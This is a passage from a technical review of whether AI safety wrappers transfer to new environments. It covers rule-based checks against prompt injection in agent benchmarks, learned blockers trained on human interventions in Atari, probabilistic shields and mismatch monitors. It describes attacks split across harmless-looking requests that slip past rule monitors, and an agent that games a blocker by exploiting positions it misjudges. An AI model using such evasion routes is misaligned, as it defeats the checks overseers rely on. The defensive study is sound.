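Only the Slack rule had much success in its own suite, and it had none in the others. It covered the tool for posting to a Slack channel but not the tool for sending email, although an attacker can leak the same secret through either. The other three rules caught almost nothing even in their own suites. Wang, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the agents, which rarely followed the injected instructions there and so left the rules little to catch. The zeros these three rules scored in other suites are therefore only weak evidence that they don't transfer.

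The travel rule did better on office tasks than on travel tasks, perhaps because the two suites share some tools. So there was some transfer between suites, but it seems to have depended on unplanned overlap.

On the Slack tasks, an approved list based on one model's behaviour also stopped between 50% and 90% of harmless runs when the agent was a different model, Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral 24B. The rules blocked every attack on all six models tested, but the Mistral agent completed only 10% of its harmless tasks.

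AgentSpec also failed on a benchmark that spreads each attack over several harmless-looking requests. Its rules never fired because each tool call satisfied them, and between 80% and 100% of attacks succeeded. These attacks work like the split payment, but in file systems, databases and web browsers. The comparison came from researchers promoting their own learned monitor, although lead author Haoyu Wang also led the work on AgentSpec.

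### ActGov between two benchmarks

A larger test, with rules that a machine proposed and a solver checked, produced the opposite failure. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a wrapper that first converts each tool call into a short record. The record covers, for example, whether the action sends data out, whether the user's task authorises that, and whether an argument came from the user or from untrusted content. The wrapper then applies fixed rules to the record to reach a decision. Because a rule refers to "untrusted content" rather than to a particular email address, it should apply to many different resources.

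GPT-5.5 proposed the rules over ten rounds of revision, and people reviewed them. A solver called Z3 checked them by searching for a counterexample, a record r and a decision v such that

(r is a possible record) and (the policy gives v for r) and (v violates a safety requirement).

If no such pair exists, the policy meets every requirement on the list for every possible record.

The researchers built one policy for AgentDojo and another for AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer and less predictable tasks. They tested each policy on both benchmarks, with DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent.

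| Tested on | Policy | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn | None | 0.767 | 0.729 | 0.086 |
| AgentDyn | Built for AgentDyn | 0.600 | 0.511 | 0.007 |
| AgentDyn | Built for AgentDojo | 0.100 | 0.075 | 0.000 |
| AgentDojo | None | 0.878 | 0.839 | 0.061 |
| AgentDojo | Built for AgentDojo | 0.755 | 0.713 | 0.000 |
| AgentDojo | Built for AgentDyn | 0.224 | 0.302 | 0.000 |

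The transferred policy made the agent less useful but no less safe. On AgentDyn's 60 tasks, the rates correspond to about 46 completed tasks without a policy, 36 with the policy built for AgentDyn and 6 with the one built for AgentDojo. Zhang and colleagues describe the transferred policies as maintaining "absolute safety", but few attacks can succeed when the agent does so little. The improvement in safety is also small. With 280 attack cases in the test, 0.007 is two successful attacks, so the transferred policy prevented two more attacks than the local one, while the agent completed 30 fewer harmless tasks.

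AgentDyn is a hard benchmark for defences generally. *AgentDyn* (2026) reports that an undefended GPT-4o completed about half its tasks under attack on both benchmarks, while the defended versions did far worse on AgentDyn than on AgentDojo. This is partly because, as Zhang and colleagues note, legitimate AgentDyn tasks often require the agent to take an address or a file name from outside content, where attackers also put theirs. But AgentDyn's difficulty cannot explain the whole loss, since the policy built for AgentDyn did badly on AgentDojo, the easier benchmark.

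Zhang and colleagues don't report which rules did the blocking, but the permissions behind one rule may explain the drop from 36 tasks to 6. Eight of the AgentDojo policy's 11 rules also appear in the AgentDyn policy, and the other three, which concern travel bookings and Slack messages, seem too narrow to account for the drop. One of the shared rules blocks any action that the task's permissions don't cover. ActGov derives those permissions from harmless tasks in the benchmark used to build the policy, so they may not cover unfamiliar tasks.

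The solver could not have prevented the loss, because it searches for decisions that violate a safety requirement, and blocking a harmless action doesn't violate one. If every requirement were a prohibition, a policy that blocked everything would pass. The solver also checks only the records, so it cannot detect when a record describes a new environment poorly.

When moved to other environments, the AgentSpec rules missed dangers and ActGov blocked actions needlessly, largely because they treat unfamiliar actions differently. The AgentSpec rules checked calls to a list of tools and let calls to all other tools through, while ActGov permits only what it recognises as authorised.

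Writing a new policy from a small amount of data from the target environment worked better than reusing one written for another environment. In a separate experiment, DeepSeek-v4-pro wrote a policy for AgentDyn from a quarter of the training data, with no human review. Under this policy, 0.7% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed half of the harmless tasks, compared with a tenth under the human-reviewed policy from AgentDojo.

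## Blockers learned from examples

Someone has to think of an accident before they can write a rule against it. Saunders and colleagues claimed in 2017 that hand-coded danger detectors don't scale to complex domains where accidents are diverse, but they made the claim in one sentence of a footnote and gave no experiment to support it. The AgentSpec results give it some support, because each domain needed new conditions and the rules missed dangers that nobody had listed.

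An alternative to defining danger in words is to have a person block dangerous actions for a few hours and then train a classifier to imitate the person's decisions. But all the examples come from one environment, so the classifier may learn features that signal danger only there.

### Imitating a human overseer

The scheme, human-intervention reinforcement learning, builds on *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which treats the agent as a black box. The earlier paper tested blocking in Catcher, a simplified Pong, where moving the paddle above a speed limit counted as a catastrophe. Saunders and colleagues added a classifier trained to replace the human.

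An untrained agent first played an Atari game slowly enough for one of the researchers to watch every frame. For about four hours, the researcher blocked any action that was about to cause a catastrophe. The software stored each state and proposed action, with a label recording whether the researcher had blocked the action.

The researchers then paused the game and trained a neural network on these examples. The resulting Blocker takes a game image and the proposed action as input and produces a score between 0 and 1. It blocks the action if the score exceeds a threshold.

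If most harmless actions score about 0.02 and one dangerous action scores 0.3 (invented numbers), a threshold of 0.5 misses the dangerous action but 0.1 catches it. A lower threshold misses fewer dangerous actions but blocks more harmless ones, so Saunders and colleagues suggest starting very low and raising it until the agent can learn the task. A threshold chosen this way fits the scores in one game. In another game, harmless actions might score 0.2, and a threshold of 0.1 would block them all.

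Finally, the Blocker took over from the human, and the agent trained at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

### Results in three games

Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose one for each game.

| Game | Catastrophe | What the Blocker does instead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle enters a strip at the bottom of the screen | Sends "up" | No catastrophes |
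| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | Sends the same action without "fire" | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | Makes the agent choose again | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, so eliminating them in two games is a real achievement. In Road Runner, the death rate fell by a factor of 50, but the agent still died about once every 10,000 frames, or about 1,600 times over 16 million frames.

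Road Runner was harder partly because the agent could gain from dying. The player scores points while running from a coyote. An agent that dies at the right moment on Level 1 repeats part of the level, where it earns more than it would on Level 2. Training therefore rewarded any way of dying that the Blocker did not block.

An early version of the Blocker kept deaths rare for about the first 16 million frames of training. The agent then learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Saunders and colleagues presume that the Blocker failed because this position looked unlike the others. The game and its danger hadn't changed, but the agent had learned behavior that took it outside the situations the examples covered.

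The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the network, which cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. They don't mention adding pictures of the corner, so mislabelled examples were probably part of the problem, along with the unfamiliar position.

The examples for Space Invaders also had a gap, but Saunders and colleagues noticed it in time. The agent starts on the left, and once the human had blocked its shots at the left barrier, it stayed beyond that barrier and rarely went under the other two. The researchers estimated that collecting examples at all three would take 70 hours, so they started some episodes in the centre and on the right instead. Even within one game, they didn't rely on examples from one barrier to cover the others.

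### A new agent in the same game

The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when other agents played, and those agents still mastered the game. Some had different network designs, and one used a different learning algorithm.

In Pong, a blocker transfers between agents because whether "down" takes the paddle into the strip depends on the paddle's position and the game's dynamics, not on which agent sends the command. A new agent changes only how often each position comes up. That can cause errors when some positions are missing from the examples, as in Road Runner, but Pong has few positions to cover.

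When Saunders and colleagues say that the Blocker "transfers perfectly", they mean from one agent to another. Each game had its own definition of danger, labelled examples and trained network. They didn't try the Pong Blocker in Space Invaders, which has no forbidden strip to recognise and no paddle to move up.

The agent also still needs its Blocker after it has learned a task. Agents that were heavily penalized for catastrophes, but not blocked from causing them, never stopped causing them. In Pong, even an agent that had mastered the game under the Blocker attempted a catastrophe about once in 100 episodes. As it kept learning, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. The attempts stopped only when the researchers switched off learning and made the agent always take its most probable action. An agent that continues to learn in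 a new environment will therefore probably still need a blocker, and that blocker will need examples from the new environment.

### The cost of new examples

Saunders and colleagues give a formula for the human time C that it takes to train a Blocker:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time a person needs to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the classifier needs, and ρ is the number of observations the person has to watch for each catastrophic one. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, so

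C = 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

The low ρ came from using an untrained agent, which headed for the strip again and again. Once the agent had learned to avoid it, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that was already this careful, the time would have been

C = 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 111 days.

It would take a person 111 days without sleep, or 333 eight-hour shifts, to teach a network about one strip of the screen. This matters for moving to a new environment because an engineer would normally bring along an agent that has already trained somewhere similar, and the better that agent avoids danger, the longer a person has to wait for examples of it. More varied dangers would also raise N, which was small in Pong because the danger was simple.

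Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, used two shortcuts that a simulator allows. They started some episodes next to the obstacle and hid the penalty for hitting it, so that the agent kept making the mistake. Both shortcuts would be unattractive on a real road because they would risk real collisions. Judging each observation took only about 0.1 seconds, and labelling took between three and five hours per environment.

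Choosing better examples can also save labour. In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) trained two blockers for Island Navigation, a small grid where stepping into water is the catastrophe. One learned from the play of an ordinary trial-and-error agent, and the other from a planner that compared possible moves using a learned model of the grid.

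| Labelled steps | Accuracy, planner's play | Accuracy, ordinary agent's play |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78% | 57% |
| 750 | 85% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 78% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 86% |

Prakash and colleagues suggest that the planner's play covered a better spread of situations. The number of labels is therefore not very informative unless one also knows whose behaviour produced them.

Prakash and colleagues' results also show that a perfect test score doesn't guarantee full protection. The blocker trained on 1,000 steps of the planner's play caught every dangerous action in its test set. But when they used blockers trained on 1,000 steps to protect their own agent, it still went into the water 22 times during training, compared with 100 times without a blocker. They don't explain why the blockers protected the agent less well than the test score suggested. The most likely reason is that the learning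 agent reached situations that were rare or absent in the test set, although the grid was the same.

### Unseen layouts of the same game

*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton et al., 2019) came closer to testing a blocker in a new environment. Agents trained on a limited number of 5×5 grid layouts containing walls, lava and a goal, then faced unseen layouts from the same distribution with no further learning. Agents that performed perfectly in training still walked into lava on the unseen layouts, and some catastrophes remained even after training on 1,000 layouts.

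Kenton's team then added a classifier that predicted how likely each action was to be catastrophic. It blocked an action when that probability exceeded 50%, according to a blog post by their research group at Oxford (OATML, 2019). That threshold treats missing a dangerous action as no worse than blocking a safe one, unlike the cautious threshold in the Atari experiments.

The classifier reduced catastrophes on unseen layouts, but the paper's curves show that agents using it also solved fewer levels. The paper's text gives no figures for this drop, and according to the blog post, the modifications did not reduce the share of levels solved. Some drop would be unsurprising, because an agent whose only route runs beside lava can get stuck if the classifier mistakes the safe step for a dangerous one.

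A classifier can help here because recognising lava in the square the agent is about to enter is easier than the agent's task of finding a route to the goal. The classifier will work on any layout if it learns to check that square, but not if it memorises where lava appeared in training. With only a few training layouts, both may fit the examples equally well.

Kenton and colleagues also ran experiments in CoinRun, a platform game, but neither the main text nor the appendix reports a test of the blocking classifier there. The experiments tested ensembles, which combine several trained agents, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. Averaging the ensemble didn't significantly reduce catastrophes.

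*IndustryNav* (2025) finds the same weakness on a larger scale in agents trained to navigate simulated warehouses. For an agent that learned by imitating a planner, the collision rate rose from 16.12% on new routes in familiar warehouses to 29.63% in unseen warehouses. For an agent trained by reinforcement learning, it rose from 18.98% to 25.45%. These agents had no wrappers, so the results show that unseen layouts still make navigation less safe, but not how much a learned blocker would help.

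### Dangers that take several steps

An agent about to step into lava in a grid can avoid it by stepping elsewhere. Saunders and colleagues call such catastrophes "locally avoidable", because a correction just before the catastrophe is enough to prevent it. They chose only such catastrophes for their three games, so the human overseer didn't need to be good at playing them. Losing a point in Pong would not have qualified, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames before the ball passes the paddle.

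CoinRun has delayed dangers too. According to OATML, a jump can take about five steps to end in lava, and the agent can't change course in mid-air. A blocker would have to stop the jump at take-off, while the agent is still on solid ground. To recognize a dangerous jump, it needs to know how far the agent will travel, which depends on the agent's speed and the game's dynamics.

Warnings are also less reliable over longer time spans. OATML reports that when the ensemble's agents had trained on only ten levels, disagreement among them helped predict a catastrophe one step ahead. It helped less over a ten-step window, where catastrophes were much harder to predict in any case.

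Xu and colleagues isolated the effect of dynamics with two versions of a simple simulation. In both, a puck has to reach a target without entering a forbidden area, and its top speed is 0.025 units per step. The versions differ only in how quickly the puck can change speed:

- In PuckWorld-H, the maximum acceleration is 0.025, so the puck can stop from full speed in 0.025 / 0.025 = 1 step.
- In PuckWorld-L, it is 0.002, so stopping takes 0.025 / 0.002 = 12.5 steps, or 13 in practice.

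The blocker adapted from the Atari scheme for these tasks checks only the next step. It worked in PuckWorld-H but failed in PuckWorld-L, with a robot arm, and in two tasks with a four-legged walker. PuckWorld-L has the same forbidden area as PuckWorld-H, and the blocker could recognise it, but by the time it did, the puck was moving too fast to stop.

To fix this, they applied the classifier to predicted future states. A learned dynamics model predicts the next several states under the agent's current policy, and the wrapper intervenes if the classifier rates any of them too dangerous. This brought catastrophes close to zero in both versions of PuckWorld.

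The number of steps to look ahead still depends on the environment. Xu and colleagues set it to 1 for PuckWorld-H, 10 for PuckWorld-L and 8 for the robot arm, and they acknowledge that choosing it requires some understanding of the task. They don't report moving a finished blocker between the two PuckWorlds. But a blocker that looks one step ahead would face the same braking problem in PuckWorld-L, even if all its training labels were correct.

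Learned predictions of delayed danger can transfer well when the dynamics stay the same. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) trained networks to estimate whether a humanoid robot could stop safely from its current state. It trained them on walking and similar movement, then tested them without retraining, using starting poses and speeds from a library of 142,220 human motion animations.

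The main estimator had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.971. Here, AUC is the probability that the estimator scores a randomly chosen safe stop higher than a randomly chosen unsafe one, and guessing would give 0.5. The movements were new but the robot's body was the same, so this is strong evidence of transfer to new behaviour but little evidence about transfer to a robot with different legs.

### Judges of language-model agents

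These experiments with games and grids are several years old, but researchers still automate human interventions. In *UniIntervene* (2026), for example, a learned module takes over when a robot in training has stopped making progress. For language-model agents, the closest recent test of transfer is *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026).

Precog-RM is a learned judge that uses the record of an agent's actions and the environment's responses to predict whether the agent will complete its task. Task completion is different from safety, since an agent can complete a refund while breaking the shop's rules, or fail without causing harm. The results therefore apply to safety wrappers only by analogy.

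Precog-RM first turns each action and response into a list of numbers with a ready-made text encoder. A small trained network condenses the whole record into one vector, z. For every new task, the judge also receives a few records with known outcomes, normally four successes and four failures. It averages the vectors of each group to get a typical success, c₁, and a typical failure, c₀. The predicted probability of success is then

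p = exp(−‖z − c₁‖) / [exp(−‖z − c₁‖) + exp(−‖z − c₀‖)]

where ‖z − c‖ is the distance between two vectors. A record that lies closer to the typical success gets a probability above one half.

Gill and colleagues trained versions of the judge on records from different agents and benchmarks, and always tested them on unseen tasks. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking and GPT-5-mini. A judge trained on one model's records had an average AUC of 0.795 on records from the other two. Training on two models' records raised the average AUC on the third to 0.835, close to the roughly 0.86 for models included in the training.

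Results were very different on three new benchmarks, Tau2-Bench (customer service), BFCLv3 (multi-step function calls) and AgentClinic (simulated medical diagnosis). The table shows the AUC on each.

| Training data | Tested on Tau2-Bench | Tested on BFCLv3 | Tested on AgentClinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau2-Bench | 0.923 | 0.745 | 0.619 |
| BFCLv3 | 0.763 | 0.879 | 0.617 |
| AgentClinic | 0.796 | 0.777 | 0.793 |
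| All three | 0.908 | 0.870 | 0.789 |
| None (random weights) | 0.829 | 0.807 | 0.678 |

On an unfamiliar benchmark, every trained judge did worse than the same network with random weights. The random version still benefits from the text encoder, which places similar actions near each other. Gill and colleagues conclude that training on other benchmarks overwrites some of this structure. The labelled examples supplied with each new task didn't make up for the loss.

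Adding a second benchmark to the training data also barely helped judges when they were tested on a third. Judges trained on Tau2-Bench and BFCLv3 scored 0.623 on AgentClinic. Training on all three, however, worked nearly as well as training a specialist for each. One judge could therefore serve several environments if its training included all of them. Gill and colleagues call the learned representation "policy-general but domain-bound", where "policy" means the model that drives the agent.

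Two papers report that judges trained on safety labels worked on some new datasets but failed on others. In *DRAFT* (2026), an ordinary fine-tuned judge trained on one dataset, AuraGen, gave nearly the same answer to every record in another, ASSEBench. A judge trained on ASSEBench did well on a third dataset, R-Judge, which has similar records and risks. *TRACE* (2026) reports the same pattern, with Pre-Ex-Bench in place of AuraGen. The two papers share much of their wording, so they shouldn't count as fully independent evidence. Both also present new methods that transferred better than ordinary fine-tuning, which suggests that the training method accounts for some of the failure.

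In other studies, safety training carried over to new material. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 2,000 synthetic agent records, and its safety judgements improved on R-Judge, which consists of real records. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) set up a defence using only 55 file-system tasks and tested it on eight other kinds of tool, including databases, online shops and GitLab, a platform for software projects. Attacks on unprotected agents succeeded in 41.0% to 63.4% of cases overall, depending on the model. With the defence, the rate was at most 13.3% for every kind of tool and every model.

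That defence changes how the agent generates its actions, so it isn't a blocker. All nine kinds of tool also belong to the same evaluation, so the attacks may have more in common than the tools do. The defence's result is still the strongest evidence here that safety learned in one environment can transfer to another. Together with the successful transfer between ASSEBench and R-Judge, it suggests that transfer depends heavily on how closely the dangers in the new environment resemble those in the training examples.

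A judge that transfers well can still make a poor wrapper. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) used a learned critic to decide when to interrupt an agent on question-answering tasks. The agent succeeded on 57.0% of tasks without interruptions, and on 51.0% or 54.0% with the critic, depending on the critic's threshold. When it was interrupted at the same rate without the critic's judgement, it succeeded on 49.0%. The interruptions themselves, rather than their timing, seem to have caused most of the harm.

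## Predicting danger and choosing a substitute action

A blocker trained on examples learns the dynamics of its first environment indirectly, from the cases people labeled. A shield uses an explicit model of those dynamics, which engineers can read, correct and replace. The model makes it possible to prove safety, but the proof covers only environments that the model describes.

### Computing a shield

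MiniGridSafe, Pranger and Könighofer's collection of small grid worlds, is a convenient example because software generates the models automatically. In its "slippery cliff" world, an agent has to reach a goal without entering lava. On the slippery tiles, the agent slips north or south with probability 0.1.

A program first translates the grid into a Markov decision process, which lists every state, every action and the probability of each result. The user supplies the safety requirement (never enter the lava) and a threshold δ. A model checker, a program that computes probabilities in such models, then calculates the risk of each action in each state. During training, a layer of code around the environment blocks any action whose risk exceeds δ.

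The risk of taking action a in state s is

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × m(s′)

The sum is over every possible next state s′. The term m(s′) is the probability of ever entering the lava from s′ if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. If s′ is in the lava, m(s′) is 1.

Suppose, in an invented layout, that an agent has to cross a slippery strip beside the lava. Moving forward takes it to dry, safe floor with probability 0.9 and otherwise slides it one tile closer to the lava. No other action is safer. On the tile next to the lava, the risk is 0.1. Two tiles away, the agent would have to slip twice to reach the lava, so the risk is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Three tiles away, it is 0.001. A threshold of 0.01 therefore keeps the agent at least two tiles from the lava, and a threshold of 0.001 at least three.

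Pranger and Könighofer trained agents on the slippery cliff with both thresholds. The agents still fell into the lava a few times, which a threshold above zero permits, but they earned high rewards early in training.

Another MiniGridSafe world contains an opponent that patrols a fixed route. The model leaves out this route and instead has the opponent always make the move most dangerous to the agent. With δ set to zero, the agent learned to reach the goal and avoid capture. Because this shield doesn't depend on the opponent's route, it should also work against an opponent that has the same moves but follows a different route, although Pranger and Könighofer don't report testing that.

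A finished shield is essentially a table of risks for one grid. Moving the lava makes the entries around its old and new positions wrong, so the changed grid needs a new shield, which the same method can build.

The threshold may not carry over either, because its meaning differs between shields. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one available. Their shield allows an action if

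δ × risk(s, a) ≤ the lowest risk of any action in s

If the safest action has a risk of 0.02, δ = 0.5 allows risks up to 0.04. A higher δ is stricter in this version but more lenient in MiniGridSafe. An engineer who copied δ = 0.01 from the slippery cliff would allow actions up to 100 times as risky as the safest one.

### When the model is wrong

According to Jansen and colleagues, the validity of the calculated risks depends only on the quality of the model. The model can be much simpler than the environment. They left out everything irrelevant to safety, such as which rewards the agent had already collected, and their models were at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full models.

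The model must include every dangerous thing the environment can do. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call a model "conformant" if it covers all the safety-relevant behaviour of the real system, including uncertainty about its dynamics. For example, a model in which a car always brakes at 8 m/s² covers only a dry road, but allowing any value from 4 to 8 m/s² would cover a wet road too.

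The slippery strip shows how quickly a guarantee can weaken. The table compares the risks in the model with those on a floor where the agent slips three times in ten.

| Distance from the lava | Modelled risk (slips 1 in 10) | True risk (slips 3 in 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 tile | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 tiles | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 3 tiles | 0.001 | 0.027 |

Slips are three times as common, and an accident three tiles out takes three slips in a row, so the risk there is 27 times as high. The error is proportionally largest where the shield's safety margin seemed largest.

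Like missed dangers, these errors add up over a task. Suppose the model gives each of ten independent steps a 0.001 chance of disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then

1 − (1 − 0.001)^10 ≈ 1.0%

If the true chance is 0.005 per step, the total is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^10 ≈ 4.9%

A designer who accepted a 1% risk has deployed a system with a risk of nearly 5%. The shield does not detect the difference because it compares the threshold with the modelled risk.

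A wrong model can also turn a safety margin into a certain collision. With a delay t before the brakes act, the stopping distance from the AgentSpec driving example becomes

d = v × t + v² / (2b)

where v is again the speed and b the deceleration. At 15 m/s (54 km/h) with a delay of 0.1 seconds, that gives

- dry road, b = 8 m/s²: 1.5 + 14.1 = 15.6 metres
- wet road, b = 4 m/s²: 1.5 + 28.1 = 29.6 metres

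A wrapper that brakes when an obstacle is 16 metres away stops the car with 0.4 metres to spare on the dry road. On the wet road, the car hits the obstacle at about 38 km/h. The wrapper measures the distance correctly and uses the right definition of danger, but it predicts the car's braking as if the road were dry.

Raising the limit to 30 metres makes the wet road safe at this speed, but on the dry road the wrapper brakes at almost twice the necessary distance. Researchers have tried to avoid this trade-off by keeping several models, learning the model from data, or detecting when the model stops fitting the environment.

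### Several candidate models

Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, begin with a list of models, each with a control rule proved safe for it. At every step, the wrapper allows only actions permitted by the control rules of all the models still on the list. It then removes any model whose prediction the result contradicts.

With a dry-road model and a wet-road model, the car would first keep the longer distance of 29.6 metres. If it then brakes and decelerates at 8 m/s², which is impossible under the wet-road model, the wrapper drops that model and 15.6 metres becomes enough. A more active version of the algorithm sometimes chooses safe actions because they help tell the models apart.

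Fulton and Platzer tested this on simulated cruise control, where a car must keep its distance from the one ahead. An unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration and changed between episodes. Their method had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, while an earlier method built around a single model had 204. It also earned more reward, because it could drop needless restrictions once it had identified the factor.

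The safety theorem assumes that one model on the original list is accurate. Suppose the car meets ice, where it can slow by only 1 m/s² and needs 114 metres to stop. The first time it braked, the result would contradict both the dry-road and the wet-road model, and the algorithm would remove both. In the published pseudocode, an action is available if it is allowed under every remaining model. With no models left, every action meets that condition, so the wrapper would block nothing. A deployed system would need an extra instruction for this case, such as to slow down.

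The accurate model also has to remain accurate. In the cruise-control tests, the unknown factor stayed constant throughout each episode. A real road can be dry for a kilometre and then wet, and by then the wrapper may have discarded the wet-road model. In a task with separate stages, such as crossing a junction and then passing a pedestrian, Fulton and Platzer restore the full list of models at the start of each stage. This helps if conditions change between stages, but not if they change during one.

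### Learned models and calculation on the move

Listing the possible models in advance is difficult when the uncertainty comes from other agents. Jansen and colleagues learn how those agents behave from observation, in the arcade game Pac-Man and in a simulated warehouse with service robots. They count the moves that the ghosts or the other robots make in small training layouts.

To make the counts reusable, they ignore exact positions and record only the zone the controlled agent is in, such as "near and to the north". The estimated probability of a move is

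P(move) = times the adversary made this move / times it made any move from this position with the agent in this zone

If a ghost at a junction went north 150 times and east 50 times while Pac-Man was near and to the north, the model gives those moves probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The program can then combine the learned behaviour with the map of another layout of the same game to compute a shield for that layout.

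This separates what changes between layouts from what stays the same. It still assumes that the adversaries behave in the new layout as they did in training, and that the zone captures everything that influences them. The formula assigns a probability of zero to any move that never occurred in the training data, so the shield treats that move as impossible. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* addresses this kind of problem with error margins, which allow for probabilities that the data cannot rule out.

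Even with a good model, computing a complete table for every new layout can take too long. The method in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) calculates the risks while the agent is moving. As a service robot travels along a corridor, the shield calculates which turns will be safe at the next junction, allowing for all the moves other robots might make in the meantime. It analyses only situations the robot could soon reach, so it can handle a large or changing building.

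However, the calculation may not finish before the robot arrives, so Könighofer and colleagues recommend the method only where the agent has an alternative such as waiting. The method also needs a correct description of how the robots move. Calculating later helps with a new floor plan, but not with motors that respond differently from those in the model.

Training an agent with a shield does not replace having a shield in the new environment. In most of Könighofer and colleagues' experiments with a two-player version of the game Snake, agents trained with a shield behaved less safely once it was removed than agents that had never had one. This happened even when agents received a negative reward during training for each action the shield blocked.

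### Detecting a mismatch

Another approach is to keep the model fixed and check whether it still fits the environment. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that track the environment's responses and raise an alarm when the model has become implausible. "Anytime-valid" means the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, such as 5%, however long the system runs.

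The monitor works as if it were gambling against the model. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on the next state at every step. It may place only bets that would not gain money on average if the model were right. If the model is right, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, so raising an alarm at 20 keeps the false-alarm probability at or below 5%.

Kurečka and colleagues give the example of an agent on a line of cells. According to the model, a move succeeds with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85. In reality, a wind blows to the right, and moves to the right succeed with a probability of 0.95. A suitable bet multiplies the stake by 1.1 when such a move succeeds and by 0.4 when it fails. Under the model, the average multiplier is at most

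0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995

so the monitor slowly loses money. In the wind, the logarithm of the stake grows on average by

0.95 × ln 1.1 + 0.05 × ln 0.4 ≈ 0.045

per step, and the stake reaches 20 after about ln 20 / 0.045 ≈ 67 steps, if the agent always moves right.

A real monitor isn't given the wind's effect and has to learn which bets succeed. In another version of the example, the agent moves left 90% of the time. A monitor given the true probabilities would need about 130 steps to raise the alarm. One that learns about each cell separately takes about 2,100, because it has to relearn the wind's effect in every cell. A monitor that uses the agent's coordinates can combine evidence from different cells and takes about 350. Its speed depends on the designer having chosen a type of information that reveals the mismatch.

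Kurečka and colleagues also compared monitors on 210,221 simulated runs in which a monitor that had access to the true probabilities had raised an alarm. Their general-purpose monitor missed 5.0% of these mismatches within 10,000 steps, while two older designs missed 15.8% and 21.5%.

The guarantee limits false alarms but not how long a correct alarm takes. If each step carried a 0.005 chance of an accident, the chance of at least one within 350 steps would be about 83%. A monitor is most useful when the mismatch shows up in harmless events first. Gentle braking at traffic lights could reveal that a road is wet before the car has to make an emergency stop, but there is no advance warning if the car meets its first wet patch during the emergency. Once the alarm is raised, the system still needs a fallback action.

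### Masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski and colleagues divide wrappers with hard safety guarantees into three types by how they change the agent's choice. Let S(s) be the set of actions the wrapper has verified as safe in state s, and let a be the action the agent proposes.

- Masking removes the unsafe actions before the agent chooses. With a list of separate actions, each safe action gets the probability π(a | s) / Σ π(b | s), where the sum runs over all actions b in S(s).
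- Replacement sends a if it is in S(s), and otherwise sends ψ(s), a safe action that the designer's replacement rule picks. This may be a random member of S(s) or the output of a separate fail-safe controller.
- Projection sends the action b in S(s) that minimises the distance between a and b.

If an agent would turn left with probability 0.6, go straight with 0.3 and turn right with 0.1, and turning left is unsafe, masking raises the other two probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25.

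The difference between replacement and projection is easier to see with a continuous action. Suppose a car's acceleration can range from −8 to +3 m/s², only values of −2 or below are safe, and the agent proposes +1. Projection changes this to −2, the nearest safe value. A fail-safe controller might brake fully at −8, and random replacement picks a value between −8 and −2.

Projection changes the agent's plan least, but it leaves no margin for error in the model. If the road is slightly more slippery than modeled and the true limit is −3, the projected action of −2 is unsafe, while full braking is still safe. Krasowski and colleagues report that Fisac and co-workers made a related argument for choosing, in an uncertain real environment, the action that moves the system farthest from danger. Projecting onto the edge of the safe set can also leave very few safe actions at the next step.

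Krasowski and colleagues compared the three types on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a drone that moves in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms, with ten training runs for each. All the wrappers prevented every safety violation. The simulator drew its disturbances from the range that the safety calculation assumed, so this confirms the theory but doesn't test what happens when disturbances fall outside that range.

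The methods differed more clearly on the drone task. On average across the algorithms, random replacement earned more reward than projection or masking and intervened less often. The table covers three of the algorithms: PPO with continuous actions, PPO with a fixed list of actions, and TD3. It gives the average reward for each in 30 test episodes after training, and values closer to zero are better.

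| Algorithm | No wrapper | Random replacement | Fail-safe replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.86 | −0.39 | −0.27 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| PPO, fixed list | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.19 | −0.26 | −0.25 | −0.16 |

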